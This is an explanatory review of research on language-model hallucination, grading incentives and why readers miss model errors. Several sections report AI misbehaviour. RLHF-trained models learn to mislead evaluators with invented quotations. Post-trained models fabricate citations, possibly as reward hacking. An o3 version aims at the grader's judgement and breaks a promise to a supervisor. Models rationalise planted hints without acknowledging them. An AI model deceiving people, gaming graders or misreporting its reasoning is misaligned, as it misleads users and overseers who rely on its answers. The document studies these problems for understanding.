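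The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of the birthdays that come up next will be new to the model. A model that imitates its training text will still supply dates for them, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

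The full version of the bound subtracts some corrections. If s is the share of one-off facts and N the number of training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and calibration is perfect, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion, so the simple version holds only for very large collections.

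The bound also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask the same mix of questions as the text answers. Each question is assumed to have one correct answer, which is picked at random, independently of the other answers, and can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text is partly false or states facts in varied ways. Good calibration is a reasonable assumption for base models, because the usual training objective pushes δ towards zero. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. Because calibration can worsen in this way, the bound does not apply to a finished chatbot.

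*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a stronger claim, a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are probably compatible, because the proof counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, and that seems to include "I don't know".

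Errors about scientific mechanisms fit the birthday model poorly, because a mechanism follows from rules that hold across many cases. They are closer to what Kalai and colleagues call errors from poor models. Their example is a *trigram* model, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it. The correct completion of "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and for the same sentence about a man it is "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time, however often the training text contains both sentences.

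A modern model uses far more than two words of context, but it can still miss a detail that determines the correct answer, such as the crowding around the carbon in tert-butyl bromide. Better models can eliminate errors of this kind, but they still cannot supply a birthday that was never in the training text. The rapid gains on well-defined physics problems are consistent with missed details being a fixable source of error.

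Invented references are hard for the theory to explain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that publications usually get several mentions, on authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists. Few publications should therefore appear only once in the training data, yet models have invented large numbers of references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Niimi's results with GPT-4.1 support them, since the model began to recall references instead of inventing them only at about 90 citations, so models can also get facts wrong that appear several times.

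The argument also has a difficulty with what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) examines the 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala from which the argument grew. In that framework, a fact is anything that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia lacks, even if it is true, and a model trained on the bixonimania papers could repeat them without hallucinating. The later version separates valid statements from false ones but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. That assumption makes the mathematical result stronger, because it shows that clean data would not be enough to prevent errors, but it leaves out errors that models copy from false sources.

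### Why a guess costs nothing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the facts it lacks. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, even 1%.

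"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

The remedy they propose is to make wrong answers cost something and to state the cost in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

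p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version has 3.) A model that answers at 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, while abstaining scores 0.

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, 3-point penalty | Best choice with the penalty |
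|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | Abstain |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

The scoring rule can change which model looks better. Kalai and colleagues tested several models without web search on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The next table shows the results as percentages. The last column subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. For the last four models, the shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or two.

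| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21 | 77 | 3 | −56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16 | 21 | 63 | −5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 7 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 gives the fewest right answers of the four larger models but ranks second among them when a point is deducted for each wrong answer.

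The same rule discourages a simple fix. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who judged the change by accuracy would have rejected it.

The table also shows that newer models don't consistently abstain more. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, which came out a few months earlier. But Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month, and one almost never abstained while the other abstained on a third of the questions. The difference seems to depend more on the developer's choices than on the release date. When the question stated a penalty, all four larger models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, their scores were negative, so they would have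 scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues ran these tests in February 2026, and developers have since replaced all of the models tested. Queen and Zou found that the newest models rarely invent references, but that could be because they have memorized more works or because they decline to answer more often.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation entirely in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, cannot withhold an answer because it has to produce a next token, and that its probabilities reflect how common a wording is rather than the model's knowledge. In their view, only an outside check can help. Theirs is a program that compares claims with a structured knowledge base and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails, and they report that it prevented every false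 answer.

The outside check may well work where such a knowledge base exists, but its success does not show that nothing else could. "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and a model can learn when to write it. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that it had learned this. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered nearly everything, and the share of all questions it got right rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed about as good, it got only about 9% of the extra questions right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have gotten wrong.

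*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides more direct evidence by showing that a model's confidence in an earlier round predicted whether it would later abstain, even after accounting for the difficulty of the question and the threshold in its instructions. But the model was more cautious than its confidence required. When it was 80% confident and the stated threshold was about 67%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

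A better objection to the grading account is that tests affect training only indirectly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations do not themselves cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence which data, methods and versions developers keep. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under a different scoring rule to see whether it hallucinated less, so this part of their case still rests on reasoning about incentives.

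Their scheme also suits short questions better than explanations, because an explanation with nine true sentences and one false one is only partly right. A good answer about the colliding carts might give the common velocity and admit doubt about the reason, but a test that marks only the chosen letter gives no credit for admitting it.

### Training on human approval

Many developers also use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. This training can reward errors that the raters miss.

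Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that are now very old. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote short programs. For the first task, they tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of such arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests, which imitated how human evaluators checked code.

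The team then recruited 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, to judge answers about the passages, and ten students with programming experience to judge the code. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program, and did not know which version of the model had produced it. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

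| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | Preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

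Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics. One evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason. Precise figures and quoted studies are part of the domain style that readers expect from an expert.

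The team also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused models to mislead people.

These results are old and cover only two tasks, neither of which is scientific explanation. Evaluators given an hour instead of three minutes might also have caught more errors. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which human feedback reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters can recognise such falsehoods, but they are much more likely to miss a subtle error in a mechanism.

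The same effect could appear in references, because a false one looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested 12 versions of openly available models, from base models to fully post-trained ones, on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. This comparison supports the idea that asking post-trained models for references leads them to invent some, which Naser's audit could not establish.

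A longer answer has more room for invention, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for length without mentioning citations. The results for the two prompts still differed by 28.4 points, or 12.6 under the analysis fixed in advance. In another test, a scoring model given only surface features, with no information about whether the cited works existed, scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

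This looks like the effect of a reward for appearing well sourced, though Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". The study predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not. Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions, so they supply citations when users ask for them. Deciding between these explanations would require changing the reward during training and comparing the results.

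In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model may also learn to aim at the grader's judgement itself. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

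The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For the late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

A broken promise in a coding task is quite different from a false account of a chemical reaction, and OpenAI did not release these versions. The result still matters here because many graders cannot tell a true mechanism from a well-written false one, so if a model aims for their approval, their grades won't push it towards the true one. The 9% figure is more encouraging because it suggests that a grader known to reward honesty can have a large effect.

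### Reasons for an answer that is already fixed

In textbooks and worked solutions, an explanation that follows an answer nearly always supports it. So when a prompt contains an answer, the most likely continuation is an explanation that supports it, even if the answer is wrong. This probably contributed to GPT-3.5's false rule about colliding carts, since its prompt contained the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a study that added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question and asked the model to justify its choice. Models usually chose the suggested answer and argued for it, although they would often have picked another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

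*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes similar behaviour on realistic prompts without planted hints. Models with a leaning towards "yes" or "no" gave justifications that contradicted each other. For example, a model that leans towards "yes" might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when separately asked the reverse, and give reasons both times.

Requests for explanations also often contain the answer. Someone who asks why blue light from screens inflames the eyes assumes the cause as firmly as if a hint had been planted in the question. A reader who doubts the cause can ask whether blue light inflames the eyes at all, but a newcomer has less reason to question it.

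A model can also reach the right answer by a route it does not describe. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that models sometimes make a mistake in their written steps, correct it internally and never mention the correction. A reader who followed the steps literally would get a different answer. (The model that described carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59 had likewise used another method, though the steps it gave were valid.)

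In other cases, the written steps do guide the answer. Researchers test this by altering the steps. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for example, replaces them with dots or a misleading argument and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model had probably reached the answer before writing the steps. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The paper also cites earlier work in which reasoning models gave more faithful accounts than other models, but that work used only one kind of hint, on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

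The difficulty of the task also matters, as the title of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) indicates. A model can often recall a familiar fact in one step, so the reasoning it writes around that fact isn't needed to reach the answer, but a long calculation requires somewhere to keep the intermediate results. Counting letters is a small example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. The two models differ in other ways, but the spelling very probably helped, because a language model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters.

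Steps that don't guide the answer are not always a bad sign. If researchers insert a false argument and the model still gives the right answer, its reasoning is unfaithful by this test, but most users would prefer that to a wrong answer that follows from the false argument. Readers also can't tell from the text whether the steps guided the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even a fully consistent chain of steps looks the same whether the model worked through it or added it afterwards.

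## Experiments on why non-specialists miss the errors

In experiments, people who read a language model's explanation could barely tell whether its answer was right. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at judging. Psychologists had earlier found similar effects in human writing, where irrelevant neuroscience or a meaningless equation made a text more persuasive, mainly to people without training in the field.

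### Why expert style used to be good evidence

People take years to learn domain style. A student who can write about reaction mechanisms as chemists do has usually spent those years in lectures and laboratories, learning chemistry along with the vocabulary. Editors and referees also reject some writers who have learned only the vocabulary. A reader who can't check an explanation's content is therefore right to consider its style.

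An example with invented numbers shows how much this can help. Suppose that half of all explanations are sound. When people write them, 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones have expert style. The chance that an explanation in expert style is sound is then

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 90%.

Now suppose that a language model writes the explanations. Half are still sound, but the model gives expert style to 99% of the sound ones and 95% of the unsound ones. The same calculation gives

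0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 51%.

Readers' habit of judging explanations by their style was reasonable because unsound explanations used to look amateurish. Readers can infer almost nothing from the style of a language model's explanation about whether it is sound, because the model's unsound explanations do not look amateurish.

Readers often don't know who wrote a text. If people and the model each write half of the explanations, expert style raises the chance that an explanation is sound from 50% to 64%. The model's output therefore also makes style a weaker sign of soundness in human writing.

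Expert style is no better as evidence of soundness when the model is more accurate. If 95% of a model's explanations are sound, expert style raises the chance that a given explanation is sound from 95% to 95.2%. The model's record gives readers good reason to trust it, but they still can't use style to pick out the unsound 5%.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

People also give weight to scientific detail that is irrelevant to an explanation. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant neuroscience added.

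One finding was the "curse of knowledge". Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of other people know it, when the true figure is 50%. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The added neuroscience was that brain scans show the curse happens because of circuits in the frontal lobe. All thinking happens somewhere in the brain, so naming the place doesn't explain the mistake.

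*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original results. All three groups preferred the good explanations on average. But 81 people without training and 22 students taking a neuroscience class rated the bad explanations higher when they included an irrelevant sentence about neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they rated the good explanations lower when the sentence was added.

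For some years it was unclear whether the effect was real. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reported that attempts to replicate it, and a similar effect of brain images, had largely failed. In its own experiments, people called a neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and criticised the identical study when it did not. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (Farah and Hook, 2013) found little evidence that brain images are especially persuasive.

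Later work supports the effect of neuroscience wording but not of brain images. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students. In one of them, irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and bad explanations, and brain images added nothing. Väth and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people that found a mild but reliable effect on laypeople. The effect of wording is the relevant one here because chatbots mostly produce text.

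Väth and colleagues' own results are more mixed. Over 13 years of a university course, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding a neuroscience sentence to the good explanation lowered its average rating from 0.83 to 0.28. The exercise used a single item, and the pattern settled only after about 400 ratings, which is a reason to be cautious about small studies.

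The team then recruited 430 people online, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience, and used all 18 of the original findings. The irrelevant sentence raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Experts rated bad explanations lower when they included it. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. Some experts with years in academia still gave bad explanations a 2 or a 3.

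### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested 200 Americans who said they had a master's degree or a doctorate and had read research reports. Each read two abstracts from good journals, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and included an equation "to describe sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

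Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated the abstract with the equation.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

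People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology were unaffected. Eriksson counts the medical graduates as unaffected too, but there were only 16 of them, too few to tell. The overall effect was small compared with the variation between individuals, which had a standard deviation of 21 points.

The equation swayed people who had read over 100 research reports at least as much as people who had read 10 to 100. One of the abstracts came from sociology, so some of the social scientists were judging work close to their own subject. They probably knew enough to follow the abstract, but not enough to see that the equation didn't belong in it. Eriksson suspects that training in mathematics explains the difference between science graduates and the others, but did not test this, and the groups may differ in other ways.

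### Nonsense from a scientist

A speaker's profession can make a meaningless statement seem more credible. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showed obscure, meaningless statements to 10,195 people in 24 countries and attributed each to a scientist or a spiritual guru. Across all the countries, people found the scientist more credible. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, reports that a sample of 301 participants gave the scientist's statement an average of 4.34 on a seven-point scale and the guru's 3.69.

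*Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* reports that the effect appeared in every country studied, but its size varied with people's beliefs. It was strongest among atheists, while religious people tended to find meaning in both speakers' statements. Trusting scientists is generally sensible, but the participants extended that trust to a sentence that no scientist could have had grounds for. Chatbots write like scientists and often name several, so readers may trust them in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

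Asking another model whether a text is credible may not solve the problem, because models also respond to surface cues. Guan gave the same statements to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had each respond both as itself and in the role of a human participant. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the models rated the spiritual leader as more credible than the scientist, whereas people had favored the scientist. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, still meaningless, the models rated the scientist as more credible in 10 of 12. They seem to have rated how well the speaker matched the vocabulary. The test was small, with only two statements in each style.

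All of these effects are modest, and people still preferred good explanations to bad ones on average. But the bad explanations were easy to detect, since a reader can notice that an explanation is circular by rereading it. Rereading usually won't reveal a false mechanism in chemistry or medicine.

### Judging whether a model is right

Steyvers and colleagues, whose materials include the question about colliding carts, measured how well people judge real answers from language models. They showed 122 Americans 40 questions each, with a model's answer and default explanation for every question, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Most participants had no training in the subjects.

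The team measured discrimination by AUC, the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same measure applies to the probabilities that the model gave to its own answers. Participants did not see those probabilities.

| Model | Questions | AUC for people | AUC for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
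| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia with short answers | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Given 100 such pairs from GPT-3.5, people would rank about 59 correctly, and the model's own probabilities would rank about 75 correctly.

People were also overconfident about the exam answers, partly because of how the questions were chosen. The team picked them to cover all levels of model confidence about evenly, which brought in more questions that the model was unsure of, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. A participant who expected its performance on a more ordinary set of questions would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because someone who expects too much of every answer can still trust the right ones more.

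On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time, so disagreeing did not make them more accurate. Across the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants scored 51% and the model scored 52%.

The participants may have missed the errors because the explanations contained few clues that a non-specialist could find. A model that explains an answer it has already chosen will usually support that answer, whether or not it is right. Careless reading is another possible cause, but to distinguish the two, the team would have needed specialists to judge the same explanations.

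### Length and confidence

The team asked another 179 people to judge responses with a long explanation, a short one, or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Responses with no explanation were about nine words long and gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanation was long.

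About a hundred words of reasoning did not help these readers judge whether the model was right. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Both are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the team varied the model's stated confidence regardless of whether it was right, and people paid attention to that confidence. The comparison between lengths is still fair.

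The preference for longer explanations isn't specific to chatbots. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier findings that people prefer explanations that are longer, give more causes, or add an empty label for the thing being explained. Training on human approval can pass these preferences on to a model. Length may also be a reasonable sign of effort in human writing, but a model can generate long explanations easily.

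### Medical answers compared with doctors' answers

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. The team then showed non-experts a mixture of doctors' answers and both kinds of model answer. The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the highly accurate model answers 44 and the less accurate ones 40. These differences are small enough to be chance, so length cannot explain the study's results.

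Three experiments involved 300 people in total. In one, participants guessed whether a doctor or a model had written each answer, and were right 50% to 53% of the time. They felt about as sure when they were wrong as when they were right. They also rated the model's answers slightly easier to understand, at about 4.5 on a five-point scale compared with 4.3 for the doctors'.

In another experiment, people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the inaccurate model answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. Many said they would follow the advice, including potentially harmful advice, or would seek medical attention that they didn't need. They rated the accurate model answers higher than the doctors'.

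One question in the paper was whether lung reduction surgery would fix a patient's subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no. The air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and the treatment is to drain it through a tube between the ribs. The model's answer was that the surgery might improve the condition but that this "is not guaranteed". Surgeons use lung reduction to treat emphysema of the lung tissue, a different condition with a similar name. A patient who has seen "lung reduction" and "emphysema" together has no reason to object, and the cautious wording makes the answer sound responsible.

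"Inaccurate" is a little strong for the whole group. Each physician rated an answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and an answer with three maybes and one yes went into the lower group. The doctors' answers are also easy to beat on presentation. They are hurried notes with spelling mistakes, and one copies out most of the patient's question before answering it. Readers may have been comparing a tidy wrong answer with an untidy right one, which is a fair test of how much presentation matters but weak evidence of how patients judge a careful doctor.

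The models in both studies are old, and the best models of late 2026 make far fewer errors on questions like these. A person who trusts them without checking will be right much more often than the participants were, but the models' improvement doesn't make anyone better at telling which answers are wrong. The remaining errors may well be harder to spot, though only a new experiment could show this.

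### When a hedge or a warning helps

A warning helps people choose between answers only if it appears more often on the wrong ones. With invented numbers again, suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that "I am not sure" appears in 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Answers with this warning are right 25% of the time, and answers without it are right 67% of the time. A disclaimer on every answer, like Galactica's, leaves each answer's chance of being right at 50%.

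Steyvers and colleagues found that people respond to hedges. Across all three models, participants were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". The team then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's own probabilities by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched, such as ratings of hedged explanations for answers to which the model had given a low probability. Both calibration and discrimination improved in this subset.

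That is encouraging, but nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that hedged this way. Participants saw a mixture of honest and misleading hedges, and might have relied on them more, or less, if the hedges had been consistent. The improvement also depends on the model's probabilities being informative. People in the selected cases were better at recognising doubtful answers but did not choose better answers themselves, because they had no knowledge to replace the model's. Outside an experiment, they could have looked the question up or asked somebody.

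A study of medical advice seems to contradict these results. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in children. Five of the chatbot's replies were inaccurate. People often spotted the errors, tone made little difference, and disclaimers had uneven effects.

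On average, 75% of people agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was. Pooling the published answers and counting ties as half gives about a 78% chance that a person rated an accurate reply above an inaccurate one. This figure is only roughly comparable to an AUC, but it is much higher than the AUC of 0.59 or 0.60 in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

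Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the errors themselves. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write deliberately inaccurate replies about complaints that most adults know something about. One reply told a person with worsening heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is "never dangerous", and only 11% thought that was accurate. A less sweeping error, which put a headache with disturbed vision down to "probably just eye strain or dehydration", was thought accurate by 36%. Steyvers and colleagues used mistakes that models had made by accident, many of them on exam questions where untrained people score about 35%. Shekar and colleagues also used a model's real mistakes. Both sets of mistakes are closer to what a person faces when asking about something unfamiliar.

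The result on tone has a different weakness. The table averages the published ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Intended tone | Replies | How confident it sounded | Willingness to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Confident | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate | Tentative | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate | Confident | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate | Tentative | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

People rated accurate replies as confident whatever their intended tone, and rated inaccurate ones near the middle of the scale. So either the confident and tentative replies were not worded very differently, or people called a reply confident when they agreed with it. Denecke and Gabarron did not check that the tones differed. The reply about eye strain counted as tentative because it included "probably", but "just" in the same sentence makes it more reassuring. The doubt is much easier to notice in a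 phrase like "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

People were more willing to follow the tentative inaccurate replies than the confident ones. A mild hedge may make bad advice seem more reasonable, as it could have in the answer about lung surgery. This evidence is only suggestive, because the replies also concerned different complaints, Denecke and Gabarron did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimers, and everyone saw the replies in the same order. Steyvers and colleagues showed different people the same question with different wordings, so their experiment provides much better evidence about tone.

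The same problem affects the disclaimers. Among replies with a disclaimer, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50%, for an accurate reply about a rash, to 89%, for the reply that dismissed heartburn. The heartburn reply ended by saying that it was no substitute for a professional opinion, but its bad advice also gave people good reason to want another opinion. When an inaccurate reply about a rash had no disclaimer, 88% would still seek a second opinion. The disclaimers also ranged from a stock phrase to an instruction to call an ambulance, so the study can't show the effect of a standard one.

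Together, the two studies suggest that explicit doubt about a particular answer works better than a general warning or a slightly softer tone. Neither tested a chatbot that expressed doubt only when there was reason to, with people who were free to check its answers.

### Whether experts do better

People who think they know a subject are not much better at spotting errors in it. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on questions in each subject, and compared those who expected to get more than half right with the rest. For GPT-3.5, the more confident group had an AUC of 0.600 and the others 0.579, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Denecke and Gabarron found no clear link between trust in the chatbot and people's confidence in understanding health information. Both studies relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge or understanding, and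 neither recruited specialists.

Training affects how people read broad scientific claims. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared 192 laypeople with 240 people who had graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Both groups rated sentences such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which doesn't say how many patients benefit or which ones. Laypeople found such sentences more credible, and thought they applied to more people, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. When a chatbot omits a study's qualifications, a specialist is therefore more likely to supply them from memory, while a lay reader is more likely to accept the claim as written.

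Doctors did much better than Shekar and colleagues' lay readers at recognising a chatbot's answers about drugs. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 70 questions that clinicians had sent to a German hospital's drug information centre, both from the centre's physicians and from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Three doctors compared each pair without knowing which answer was the chatbot's. Each preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time and identified nearly every chatbot answer. They had the advantage of seeing both answers together, and the chatbot's were more than twice as long.

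Finding the errors was harder. The table shows how many of the 70 answers each doctor thought contained a factual error.

| Doctor | Experience | Chatbot answers | Physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee in internal medicine and toxicology | 1 year | 32 | 4 |
| Trainee in internal medicine | 4 years | 23 | 5 |
| Specialist in clinical pharmacology | 23 years | 39 | 12 |

If the specialist was right about all 39 chatbot answers, the trainee with one year of experience missed errors in at least 7 of them, and the trainee with four years missed errors in at least 16. The less experienced trainee may have flagged more answers because that doctor was also training in toxicology, which is closer to the subject. But there was only one doctor at each level, so this could just be a difference between individuals. The three doctors agreed poorly with one another, so their counts are not a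 firm measure of how many errors there were. They had also recognised the chatbot's answers and may have checked those more suspiciously.

The specialist also rated the chatbot's language lower, with a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 and 5 from the trainees. One of the chatbot's answers described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. Another treated tazobactam as a sedative, although doctors give it with an antibiotic to stop bacteria from breaking the antibiotic down. Perhaps such sentences read smoothly only to people who don't know the drugs.

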